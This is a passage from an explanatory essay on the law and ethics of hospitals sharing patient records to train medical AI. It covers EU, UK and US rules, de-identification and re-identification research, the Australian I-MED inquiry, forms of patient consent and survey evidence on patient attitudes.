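The member states have accepted part of this. By early 2026, a draft in the Council had dropped the new definitions of personal data and scientific research. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) kept the principle that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states' October negotiating position would let companies train AI on personal data on the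 basis of legitimate interests, even without pseudonymisation, while people would keep a right to object. White adds that the position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training.

Max Schrems, who founded the privacy campaign group noyb, calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that AI companies could use any personal data they can get with almost no restrictions, which overstates the case for hospital records. A legitimate interest satisfies Article 6, but a developer would still need an exception under Article 9. The Commission designed its new exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that asks a hospital for 100,000 clinical records wants the health data, so it would have trouble relying on it.

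None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expected to agree on its own position in February 2027. That date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the Parliament's largest party group have paused its talks.

### United Kingdom: the duty of confidence

British hospitals must follow the UK GDPR, which has legal bases and exceptions similar to those in the EU version. They also owe patients a duty of confidence, which judges developed separately from data protection law. A hospital can have a legal basis under the UK GDPR and still breach this duty by sharing what a patient told her doctor.

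Consent lifts the duty of confidentiality, and for direct care that consent can be implied. A patient who agrees to see a kidney specialist would expect the specialist to read her notes, so nobody needs to ask her separately. Implied consent doesn't extend to building products. The Royal Free hospital relied on implied consent when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test an app that warned of kidney injury. In 2017 the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, told the hospital that this was not an appropriate basis for sharing the records, because the purpose was to test the app, not to care for those patients.

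The worked case may not involve confidential information. In *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (1999), a company wanted to pay pharmacists for details of what doctors prescribed, with patients' names removed, to sell to drug companies. The Department of Health had advised that this would breach confidence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that pharmacists would not treat patients unfairly if they concealed the patients' identities. It reasoned that patients did not own the information and so had no right to control its use once their privacy was safe. This is the closest English authority to the worked case, and it favours the hospital. It would support the hospital less if someone could readily identify patients from the stripped records, which is a greater risk here because hospital histories contain much more detail than a prescription.

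If the records are still confidential and asking patients isn't practicable, the hospital can seek approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The section, which covers England and Wales, allows confidential patient information to be used without consent for medical purposes, including research. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications after advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers whether the researchers could ask patients for consent or use anonymous data instead. Approval lifts only the duty of confidence, so the hospital must still comply with data protection law.

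The law also lets ministers direct NHS England to collect data, which GPs must then supply. Under a direction issued for COVID-19 in 2020, NHS England obtained the GP records that it later used for Foresight. Such a legal requirement overrides the duty of confidence, which is partly why the dispute over Foresight centred on the direction's purpose and not on whether patients had consented.

### The national data opt-out and the 2025 Act

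Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out generally applies when researchers rely on section 251. It does not apply to a study the patient has agreed to, disclosures the law requires, or data that no longer identify her under the Information Commissioner's standard. A patient in the worked case could therefore have opted out years earlier and still have her record, stripped of identifiers, in the training data. She can separately ask her GP practice not to share her record for anything but her own care, but that does not cover records held by a hospital.

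The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened the data protection rules for research. Most of these changes took effect in February 2026. The act defines scientific research as anything that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, and lets people consent to an area of research when its exact purpose isn't yet known. A controller also no longer has to tell people about a new research use if doing so would take disproportionate effort, even if it collected the data directly from them. It must still protect those people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information.

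A British hospital could now argue that it did not have to write to its 100,000 patients, though an EU hospital can't yet make that argument. But if the records were personal data, the British hospital would still have had to publish an explanation, and the hospital in the worked case told nobody anything.

### Names left in, or a broken promise

In variant (a) the hospital leaves the names in, and its position is much worse in all three systems. In the United States, the records remain protected health information. A limited data set can't include names, and a board would struggle to justify a waiver, since the developer in the original case can train the model without them. The hospital could ask every patient for permission. It could also hire the developer to build a model for the hospital's own operations, but the developer would then find it hard to justify using the records for a product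 of its own.

In the EU, a hospital that sends names the developer doesn't need breaches the GDPR's requirement to use no more data than necessary, and a permit under the European Health Data Space would not allow it either. In England, records with names are plainly confidential, so the hospital would need consent or section 251 approval, which would normally exclude anyone who had opted out. So patients have more legal say when the hospital leaves their names in than when it removes them.

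In variant (c), where the hospital had promised to ask first, the legal outcome depends on how it made the promise. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to ask, but section 164.502(i) forbids it to use identifiable records in ways that conflict with its own privacy notice. HHS counts de-identification as a use, so if the promise was in the notice, the hospital may have broken the rule when it de-identified the records, even though HIPAA did not restrict the later transfer. If a doctor made the promise in conversation, patients would have to rely on contract or state consumer law. The FTC pursues companies that break their privacy promises, but it has little authority over non-profit hospitals.

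In the EU, a hospital that promises to ask patients before sharing their records implies that consent will be its legal basis. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, a controller that has chosen consent can't switch to another legal basis when consent proves difficult. A hospital that promised to ask and then relied on the public interest instead could be accused of misleading its patients.

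English law is less certain. The judges in *Source Informatics* asked whether the pharmacists had treated patients fairly, and a hospital that has broken a promise will find it harder to say that it treated them fairly. But the judges also thought patients' only legitimate interest was in their privacy, and nobody in variant (c) learns who the patients are.

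## How records are de-identified and how identities come back

In all three legal systems, a hospital can share records much more freely once they no longer identify patients. The patients' protection in the worked case therefore depends on what the hospital removes and whether anyone could identify them from what remains.

### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, covering the patient and also her relatives, employers and household members. HHS's list, slightly condensed, is:

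- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (a US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- every part of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89
- phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device serial numbers
- fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs
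- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

Parts of identifiers count too, so a file that contains patients' initials fails the standard. Ruth Keller's record can give the year she was admitted (2025) but not the month (June). Her diagnoses, drugs, test results and doctors' names can all stay in.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS takes this to mean clear and direct knowledge. The hospital would fail this test if it knowingly left in a record that the patient was a former president of the state university, or if it knew that newspapers had covered a patient's unusually large multiple birth. Reading studies in which researchers re-identified similar records does not by itself count as actual knowledge. The hospital can therefore meet the standard without checking how many of its 100,000 patients have records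 that stand out.

The checklist is easiest to apply to tables, where software can blank a whole column. *Patient Privacy in the Era of Big Data* (Kayaalp, 2018) explains that doctors' notes are harder because they have no fixed fields and ordinary words can be ambiguous. "May" could be part of an admission date or a verb. Hospitals have too many notes to check by hand, so they use software to predict which words are identifiers.

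### Expert Determination

Safe Harbor can remove details that a developer needs, such as the season in which patients fell ill. A hospital that wants to keep them can hire an expert instead. The expert needs experience with statistical methods for hiding identities, but no particular degree. The usual procedure is:

1. The expert estimates how easily the expected recipient could identify patients.
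2. The expert recommends changes to the data, and makes the ones that the hospital accepts.
3. The expert measures the risk again, and repeats the process until it is very small.
4. The expert documents the methods and results, which HHS can ask to see.

To estimate the risk, the expert considers whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it sets the patient apart and whether it appears with her name in a source the recipient could check. A date of birth is risky because it never changes and is in public registers. A blood glucose reading is much safer because it varies from test to test and rarely appears with a name outside health care. The price of a register also affects the risk. When the guidance was written, North Carolina's list of voters was free and Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so the same file was riskier in North Carolina.

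The expert can delete risky values, replace them with broader ones (an age band instead of an age) or shift them slightly at random.

HIPAA doesn't set a number for a "very small" risk of identification, so two competent experts could disagree about the same file. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computers improve and new data becomes available, but the rule doesn't require one. Neither de-identification method requires a data use agreement. If a hospital doesn't use one, HIPAA doesn't stop the developer from trying to identify the patients.

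Some companies sell expert determinations on the grounds that Safe Harbor removes too much information. Kayaalp is unimpressed, since researchers can get dates and towns in a limited data set. That is a fair answer for a university team, but HIPAA still covers a limited data set and restricts its use, so a company that wants to reuse the records freely still has a good reason to pay an expert.

### k-anonymity

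One measure that experts use is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every record in it shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 other records. The identifying details are the ones that a recipient might already know about someone, such as age, sex and postcode. HHS gives an example with four patients and k = 2:

| Original record | Released record |
| --- | --- |
| 15, male, ZIP 00000, diabetes | Under 30, ZIP starting 0000, diabetes |
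| 21, female, ZIP 00001, influenza | Under 30, ZIP starting 0000, influenza |
| 36, male, ZIP 10000, broken arm | Over 30, ZIP starting 1000, broken arm |
| 91, female, ZIP 10001, acid reflux | Over 30, ZIP starting 1000, acid reflux |

Suppose you know that your 21-year-old neighbour is in the file. You can narrow her down to two records, one listing diabetes and the other influenza, but you can't tell which illness she had. If both records listed diabetes, you would know her diagnosis even though the file was still 2-anonymous. A k-anonymous file can therefore reveal a person's diagnosis without revealing which record is theirs. US rules set no minimum value for k.

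Suppose the hospital in the worked case releases each patient's age, sex and home district. Forty ages, two sexes and 100 districts make 8,000 combinations, or cells. With 100,000 patients, the average cell holds 12.5 people. If patients were scattered across the cells at random, you would expect fewer than one of the 100,000 to be alone in a cell.

Adding the month of admission over five years multiplies the number of cells by 60, to 480,000. The average cell then holds about 0.2 patients, and most cells are empty. The chance that none of the other 99,999 patients shares a given patient's cell is about e^(−0.21), or 81 percent, so adding the month makes roughly 81,000 people unique. Real patients cluster in certain ages and districts, so there would be more unique patients than calculated for the version without the month, and fewer for the version with it.

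Safe Harbor doesn't allow the month. With only the year, there are 40,000 cells, and about 8 percent of patients are the only one in their cell. But a long medical history can single people out just as the month does. Seventeen yes-or-no facts, each true of half the patients and unrelated to the others, make 131,072 combinations, more than the number of patients. The 62-year-old man in Xu and colleagues' kidney study had 475 recorded events from a single stay. To make records like his k-anonymous, a hospital would have to remove much of the detail the model learns from. Xiang and Cai (2021), in *Privacy Protection and Secondary Use of Health Data*, warn that the details Safe Harbor leaves in can identify people when combined.

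To put a name to a unique record, someone needs a second source that contains names and a way to match the two. The exact minutes between a patient's doses of a drug might be unique to her, but hardly anyone outside the hospital has a named list of those times. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The second combination is dangerous mainly because public registers list those details next to names.

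### Studies that put names back

Newspapers can be the second source. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018) compared statewide hospital records from Maine and Vermont, which had no names, with local news stories about people who had gone to hospital. They matched 28.3 percent of the names in the Maine stories and 34 percent in the Vermont stories to a single hospital record. When they cut the records down to the Safe Harbor standard, the figures fell to 3.2 and 10.6 percent. These rates apply to people whose accident or illness had made the news, and would be much lower for patients a stranger knows nothing about.

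Long patient histories left Australian health data open to re-identification. In August 2016 the federal health department published claims data for a 10 percent sample of people in its medical and drug subsidy schemes, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) showed that publicly known facts, such as the dates of operations and childbirths, could pick out individual patients' records. They found unique matches for seven prominent Australians, including current or former members of parliament. A unique match could still be the wrong person, because the right one might not be in the sample. The OAIC found that the department had broken privacy law. According to iTnews' *Health breached privacy law in open data bungle*, the government proposed making it a crime to re-identify such data,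 but the bill stalled in the Senate.

Kayaalp wrote in 2018 that software could strip identifiers from notes nearly as well as human experts. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2025) ran notes from Weill Cornell Medicine through three de-identification tools, then had a language model try to work out which patient each note described. Even after the best tool had masked all the personal identifiers it detected, the model picked the right patient for 9 percent of the notes. This attack requires information about the patients to compare with the notes, which the researchers had and an outside developer might not. But language models have improved a great deal since, so the figure may well be too low for an attacker today.

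A medical image can itself identify the patient. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers and used face-recognition software to compare the photographs with faces reconstructed from the volunteers' brain scans. The software's first choice was correct for 70 of them, or 83 percent. Hospitals can reduce this risk with tools that blur the face on a scan and leave the brain intact, but a chest X-ray has no obvious feature to blur. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a model to determine whether two X-rays showed the same person. It was about 96 percent accurate. The model doesn't produce names, but someone with one named X-ray of a patient could use such a model to look for the patient's other X-rays, and any reports attached to them, in a file with no names.

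The researchers in these studies were trying to identify people, which nobody does in the worked case. Their results are therefore relevant to the risk that the hospital imposed on its patients. That risk depends heavily on what other data the developer has. A developer with only the kidney records could do very little to identify patients, but one that also held insurance claims for the same people could match admissions, procedures and dates of treatment.

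### Identifiable to whom? The European answer

European law takes account of what else the recipient has. The Court of Justice explained how in EDPS v SRB, its 2025 ruling on coded comments. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had asked the shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It sent 1,104 of these to Deloitte, each labelled with a random code that only the SRB could trace back to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, received five complaints because the SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte.

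In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data remain personal data for everybody as long as someone has the key. The coded comments were still personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote them in some other way, such as by comparing them with other data. A way of identifying people doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The court didn't decide whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone.

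If a recipient passes the file to a third party that has the means to identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the third party does with them, even if they weren't personal for the recipient. So a European developer in the worked case might hold data that aren't personal but need a legal basis to sell them to an insurer with matching claims, even though nobody had altered the file.

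The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. The court explained that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. That reasoning fits shareholders, who could have declined to comment, better than patients, who have to tell a doctor their symptoms. But the court also said that people need the information to defend their rights against recipients later, which applies equally to patients. According to the preamble to the EU institutions' rules, courts should read those rules in the same way as the matching parts of the GDPR, so the ruling very probably covers hospitals.

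Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling goes. The European Commission put its own reading into the Digital Omnibus proposal, but the Council rejected it in February after the EU's data protection authorities objected (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). In July the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation. Under the draft, which would replace guidance from 2014, a file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) lists three criteria from the draft, which are that nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer things about the person from it. The first criterion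 would be hard to meet for a file of long medical histories, because almost every record in it is unique.

### The I-MED inquiry

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has examined a case very similar to the worked case. I-MED is Australia's largest medical imaging company, with 250 clinics. Between 2020 and 2022, it gave patients' scans and reports to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Annalise.ai used them to train diagnostic software. I-MED didn't tell the patients or ask for their consent. After the press reported this in September 2024, the OAIC made preliminary inquiries, which it describes in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025.

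I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million studies and a similar number of written reports. A study is one patient's complete imaging session, so it can contain several images. Before sharing the data, I-MED:

- separated it from the rest of its records and scanned it with text-recognition software
- replaced patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers with hashes, which are codes that a formula computes from the original
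- moved dates at random within a set number of years
- grouped unusual values into broad categories
- blacked out any text on the images or close to their edges.

Nobody can reverse the formula that turns a name into a hash, but someone who knows it can apply it to a list of names and look for matches, unless it includes a secret key. For this reason US law treats a hash made without a key as an identifier. Safe Harbor generally bars codes derived from a patient's details, so if I-MED's hashes stayed in the file, an American company doing the same would have needed an expert to assess the risk of re-identification.

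I-MED's contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and barred it from passing the data on or doing anything that would make patients identifiable. Annalise.ai found a very small number of cases in which personal information remained after de-identification. It reported them to I-MED, and the material was then deleted or de-identified.

Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, concluded that the data had been de-identified well enough to no longer count as personal information under Australian law. The rules on notice and consent therefore didn't apply, and Kind closed the inquiries without action. The test was whether anyone could reasonably identify the patients in the circumstances, so the contract and the secure storage counted in I-MED's favour. The same files might have failed the test if I-MED had published them online, as the health department did with its claims data.

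This is useful evidence of how a regulator would treat the hospital in the worked case, but weaker evidence that nobody could have identified I-MED's patients. The inquiries relied on the companies' answers and on samples they supplied. Staff found no identifiable information in the samples, but the report describes no attempt to re-identify anyone, for example by matching X-rays as Packhäuser and colleagues did. Kind accepted that some risk remained. The report presents the case as an example of good privacy practice, but says it doesn't endorse I-MED's conduct and that the regulator could still open an investigation.

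I-MED now tells the public more about its projects that use de-identified data. Its *How We Use Technology to Improve Patient Care* lists them, including the work with Annalise.ai, and explains what each is for, but doesn't mention any way for patients to keep their scans out.

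## What consent to model training would have to involve

US law let the hospital in the worked case share its records without consent, but it could still have asked patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. A hospital therefore has to disclose the facts, and the patient has to understand them and make a decision without anyone pushing her to agree.

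Medical ethicists worked out these conditions mainly for treatment and drug trials, which act on a patient's body. Some of the conditions are awkward to apply to model training because it uses only her record.

### The four conditions applied to training

Disclosure is fairly easy if the model is built for one purpose. The hospital could tell patients on one page that a named company will use their records, with names removed, to build a program that predicts kidney injury. On the same page, it could add that the company will delete the records after 90 days but will keep the program and may sell it.

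Informed consent is harder to obtain for a general model like Foresight because its developers don't yet know every way it will be used. Most of the 25 publications that Maris and colleagues reviewed raise problems with consent, and some warn that developers may later apply a model in ways that patients could not have anticipated. The hospital can still tell patients which company is getting their records, whether the company is paying for them and whether its engineers will read them, as in variant (b).

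Patients need time to understand what they are consenting to. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes a UK citizens' jury in which 18 people spent three days on this question. The organisers asked them before and after how willing they were to let researchers use their medical records without names or contact details. Twelve changed their answers, with seven becoming more willing and five less. People's first answers are therefore a poor guide to what they would think if they knew more, but no hospital can spend three days informing each of 100,000 patients.

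Patients don't need to understand how AI models are developed to give valid consent, though. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of American hospitals' patient and family councils, most of them graduates, rated their understanding of this at 2.71 out of 5. They might have rated their understanding of anaesthetics similarly, and people validly consent to anaesthetics. A patient does need to understand that a company will have a copy of her record and that she may not be able to undo its effect on the model.

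Consent given on an admission form may not be voluntary. Someone who arrives with chest pain signs whatever the receptionist hands her, and may assume that the hospital won't treat her otherwise. For *Points of contention*, Ballantyne, Moore and colleagues (2020) interviewed 42 ethics committee members, researchers and clinicians in New Zealand. Some researchers argued that patients had already agreed to research when they signed the standard forms for surgery or for joining a health service. Committee members doubted that this was valid even as broad consent. One researcher had quoted a line from a signed form that allowed future research on the patient's tissue, subject to ethics approval, and the committee replied that it covered only audits. A hospital could avoid much of the pressure of admission by asking for consent in a separate letter after the patient has gone home.

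The last condition is that the patient actually makes a decision. A signature at the end of ten pages shows that she wanted to be treated, but it is little evidence that she made up her mind about AI. Patients can normally change their minds, even after agreeing to a procedure several times. In the worked case, a patient who withdrew on day 10 might have had her record removed before training finished. After day 90 there is no record left to remove, and removing its influence from the weights is a separate technical problem. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. To be honest with patients, a consent form would have to give the date after which withdrawing can only stop new uses.

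### Manson and O'Neill: consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that the usual account of informed consent asks for too much. They say that no description of a procedure is ever complete, so consent to every detail is impossible for surgery as well as for data.

On their view, consent has a narrower role. People have standing duties to each other, such as not cutting someone open and not repeating what she said in confidence. A patient who consents waives one of those duties for a particular purpose and leaves the others in place. If she agrees to have her appendix out, the surgeon may cut into her abdomen, which would otherwise be an assault, but still may not lie to her or take out a kidney. She needs enough accurate information to understand what she is permitting, and a way to find out more if she wants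 to.

For model training, the relevant duty would be the hospital's duty to keep what it knows about a patient confidential. She could waive it by agreeing that the hospital may give her record, without her name, to companies that build medical software. She would not need a list of every program they might build, so she could consent to the training of a general model, provided she understands what kind of use she is allowing.

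A waiver of confidentiality is safe only if other duties still protect the patient. The criminal law protects a surgeon's patient from anything she didn't agree to. But a developer in the United States that receives de-identified records has no duties under HIPAA, so a patient who waives confidentiality is relying on the hospital's contract with the developer. To limit the waiver, the hospital would have to write the limits into that contract, for instance by forbidding the developer to identify patients or to sell predictions about them to insurers.

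The theory also doesn't settle whether the hospital needs patients' consent. The English judges in *Source Informatics* thought that patients had no claim over information once their privacy was protected. If they were right, the hospital in the worked case has no duty for patients to waive, so it doesn't need their consent. Variant (c) is clearer, because the hospital's promise created a duty that only the patients could waive.

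The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to one of Manson and O'Neill's reasons for requiring consent, that it protects people from deceit and coercion. If a doctor explains a serious risk clearly and the patient still misunderstands it, nobody has deceived or coerced her, but the doctor surely ought to try again. The encyclopedia adds that defenders can explain this by drawing on other reasons for consent. A similar problem would arise if many patients thought "de-identified" meant their records never left the building. The hospital would not have lied to them, but if it knew about the mistake, it shouldn't rely on their signatures. Manson and O'Neill have a good answer to the worry about unlisted uses, but a weaker one for patients who misunderstand the main point.

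### Specific, broad, dynamic and meta consent

Hospitals can ask for consent in several ways, which differ mostly in how much the patient has to decide at once. The table includes the opt-out for comparison.

| Form | What the patient decides | When | What it costs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific consent | Whether one developer may use her record for one project | Before each project | A request to every patient for every project | General models, and patients who have moved or don't reply |
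| Broad consent | Whether researchers may use her record for a wide class of projects | Once, often when she registers | One request, and a committee to check later projects | Projects that fit the wording but would surprise her |
| Dynamic consent | Each new project or change, through an app or website | Whenever something new comes up | Software, upkeep and the patient's attention | Patients who ignore the messages or don't use the app |
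| Meta consent | Which kinds of use to allow, which to refuse and which to be asked about | Once, with changes at any time | A system that stores and applies everyone's preferences | Projects that fall into several categories |
| Opt-out | Whether to object | Any time before the transfer | Publicity and a register of objections | Patients who never hear about it |

Specific consent gives patients the most information about each project, but it can require frequent requests. The Mayo Clinic shared data with 16 companies in two years. If it had asked each time, a patient whose record was in every transfer would have received a request about every six weeks. Many people would stop answering, and a model trained only on data from those who do answer may work less well for everyone else. Ballantyne and colleagues found that ethics committees mostly refused to accept cost alone as a reason for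 not asking, although members who were researchers themselves were more sympathetic.

Broad consent cuts this to one request, but that request is hard to word. "Medical research" covers a kidney model, and arguably also a general model that the developer later licenses to an insurer. The dispute over Foresight and COVID-19 research was a version of this problem. A narrower class, such as "software that helps doctors treat patients", would leave fewer people surprised by how their data is used.

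American research rules give hospitals an odd reason not to ask patients for broad consent. If a patient refuses it, an ethics board can't later waive consent for research on her identifiable records, though it can if the hospital never asked her.

Dynamic consent came out of biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research over many years and need to stay in touch with donors. It could be cheap for a health service that already has an app. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 74 percent of 1,279 UK adults surveyed in May 2026 had the NHS App or an equivalent. The service would still need another way to reach the rest. Patients who are asked often also hardly make a decision each time, because they get into the habit of tapping "agree" without reading.

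Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who proposed meta consent, wanted patients to choose how researchers should ask for their consent. Ruth Keller might allow any university project to use her data without asking, require companies to ask each time, and refuse all use of her mental health notes. The focus groups in *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients* reached no agreement about how to manage consent, but the findings suggest that patients want control over what their data is used for, who receives it and which kinds of information are shared. Meta consent is probably the best match for such mixed preferences. It would still be hard to apply to variant (d) if a university trained the model and a company then bought it.

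### Whether an opt-out respects patients

Consent has to be given, so a patient who has never heard of a scheme hasn't agreed to it by failing to object. The hospital can't tell her silence from that of someone who read the leaflet and was happy with it. The GDPR likewise requires a clear affirmative act, so silence doesn't count as consent in European law.

Many patients have never heard of such schemes. Schultz-Swarthfigure, Kelly and Zion (2022), in *Emergency department patients’ attitudes towards the use of data*, surveyed 103 patients at two Melbourne hospitals about research in general, and 52 percent did not know that researchers might use information from their visit.

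Supporters of opt-outs can accept that an opt-out isn't consent and still defend it. It lets people who mind keep their records out without making everyone else fill in forms. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that having a good opportunity to choose often matters more than how well someone uses it. On that view, a hospital that sends a clear letter with a simple way to refuse has done what it owed to a patient who throws the letter away.

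This reply seems partly right, but it depends on patients having a real opportunity to object. In 2014 the NHS sent leaflets to households across England about care.data, a plan to collect GP records centrally, and a BBC poll found that only 29 percent of adults remembered getting one. The NHS later dropped the plan. A hospital could run a similar check by phoning a few hundred patients and asking whether they knew they could object.

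For *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (2025), Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues consulted 83 people about a project in Devon and Cornwall that trains AI to predict strokes from 118,736 patients' records. The project leaves out anyone who has opted out, and nearly everyone consulted accepted this. The researchers asked directly about the opt-out only in focus groups and hospital interviews with about 30 people, all of whom thought patients had enough chance to use it. Some pointed out that social media and hospital notices would miss people who seldom use computers or hospitals, so the researchers put up posters in supermarkets, GP surgeries and post offices.

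Most participants had experience of stroke, and all had received an explanation of the project before they answered. The study is good evidence that people who know about an opt-out can be content with it, but it can't show that the other patients in Devon and Cornwall knew about it.

An opt-out also has to cover the data that the hospital shares, but England's national data opt-out doesn't apply to records that no longer identify anyone. A patient who opted out but whose records were used for training anyway might reasonably feel worse than if nobody had offered her a choice. The hospital in the worked case offered no opt-out, so it can't use this defence.

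### What patients say they want

Headlines often conflate two kinds of survey about patients and AI. Some surveys cover AI in a patient's own care, such as a program that reads her scan. Others cover the use of her record for research or training, which is the issue in the worked case.

The largest recent American survey is about the use of AI in people's care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the answers that 3,488 US adults gave the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Seventy-two percent thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them if it uses AI in their care, and 56 percent wanted to know even if the AI only scheduled their appointments. Sixty-three percent wanted more control, while 21 percent were comfortable with the control they had. None of these questions mentioned training. People who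 want to know about scheduling software would probably also want to know if a company is training a model on their records, but this is a guess.

The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* also asked 3,000 US adults about care in November 2025, and only 14 to 16 percent said they needed neither notice nor a request for permission. But people can want notice without wanting a veto. The 21 council members mentioned earlier strongly agreed that hospitals should inform all patients about how they use AI (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral on whether patients need an opt-out (3.33).

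People accept terms for research in general that they would not choose. In the Melbourne survey, 77 percent found it acceptable, or somewhat acceptable, for an ethics committee to approve research on their records without their consent. When Schultz-Swarthfigure and colleagues asked the same patients what they would prefer, 36 percent wanted to give permission first, 18 percent wanted a chance to opt out and 21 percent wanted only to be notified. Only 20 percent were happy to be neither asked nor notified, which is how the patients in the worked case were treated. As far as anyone has said, no ethics committee was involved in that case.

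Other studies of research found a similar mixture:

- In *Control, trust and the sharing of health information*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, patients generally trusted doctors, hospitals and researchers with their data. Only 7.3 percent disagreed that they had a right to control its use.
- *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* includes a 2005 survey of 1,230 Canadians. For each use of their records, 32 percent wanted a separate request, 29 percent preferred broad consent, 24 percent wanted notice and an opt-out, and 11 percent wanted neither notice nor a request.
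- *Citizens, Research Ethics Committee Members and Researchers’ Attitude Toward Information and Consent* found that 91.8 percent of 387 citizens accepted research on de-identified data if researchers informed people and asked them.
- A Singapore study in the review *Stakeholders’ perceptions of personal health data sharing* found 64 percent willing to share de-identified data without consent for each study.

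Ninety-two percent accept research with consent, and 77 percent in Melbourne accept it without. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the 15-point gap could have causes other than the lack of consent.

The surveys about training suggest that people care a great deal about who receives the data. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* asked 1,518 people in the UK about developing AI with de-identified health data. Support was 84 percent if universities or other public bodies outside the NHS did the work and 57 percent if private companies did. Only 45 percent trusted companies not to use the data for something else. The eight UK focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* were also wary of companies, but would accept their involvement if the benefit to patients was clear.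 They preferred sharing data for a specific purpose to pooling it on a large scale, so they might well have liked the kidney project better than Epic's pool. The hospital should therefore tell patients that the developer is a company and, in variant (d), that the company plans to sell the model.

A 2024 Health Foundation poll asked 7,201 people in the UK about developing AI for the NHS. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Most people support sharing personal data to develop AI in healthcare* reports that 29 percent would share any of their health data, 46 percent would share some of it and 25 percent would share none. An all-or-nothing consent question would give the 46 percent no way to express their preference. Healthcare Management's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* reports that 16 percent of people in the highest socioeconomic group would share nothing, compared with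 39 percent in the lowest.

Participants in two Dutch workshops run by Maris and colleagues, one with 17 people and one with 13, also discussed letting patients choose which parts of their records researchers could use. They worried about the burden of repeated requests, especially for research that wouldn't help the patient. Most were professionals and only a few were patients or patient representatives, so the workshops are weak evidence of how common these views are.

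### Consent to recorded consultations

A hospital that wants to use old records has to find 100,000 people to ask for their consent. When it wants to record a consultation, the patient is already in the room, so it can't plausibly say that asking her is impracticable. The difficulty is making sure that she answers freely.

In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) discuss an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY doesn't want the question recorded and declines the AI scribe on a form before the visit. According to the form, refusing won't affect the visit. At the visit, an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor explains that the tool now handles the documentation and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY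 gives in and accepts the scribe, but never asks about the drugs.

The clinic has XY's consent, but XY gave it to avoid an awkward moment with someone whose help XY needed. XY also left without medical advice, an actual harm that would never appear in the clinic's paperwork. Gerke and Simon point out that such pressure is worse for patients who can't easily find another doctor or who come from a culture of deference to authority.

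A single form can also easily combine consent to note-taking with consent to the vendor's use of the recording to improve its product, which is the issue in the Dayton lawsuit. Note-taking helps the patient if it lets the doctor look at her instead of a keyboard, but improving the product does nothing for her visit. On Manson and O'Neill's view, a patient who agrees to note-taking has waived the duty of confidence only for that purpose.

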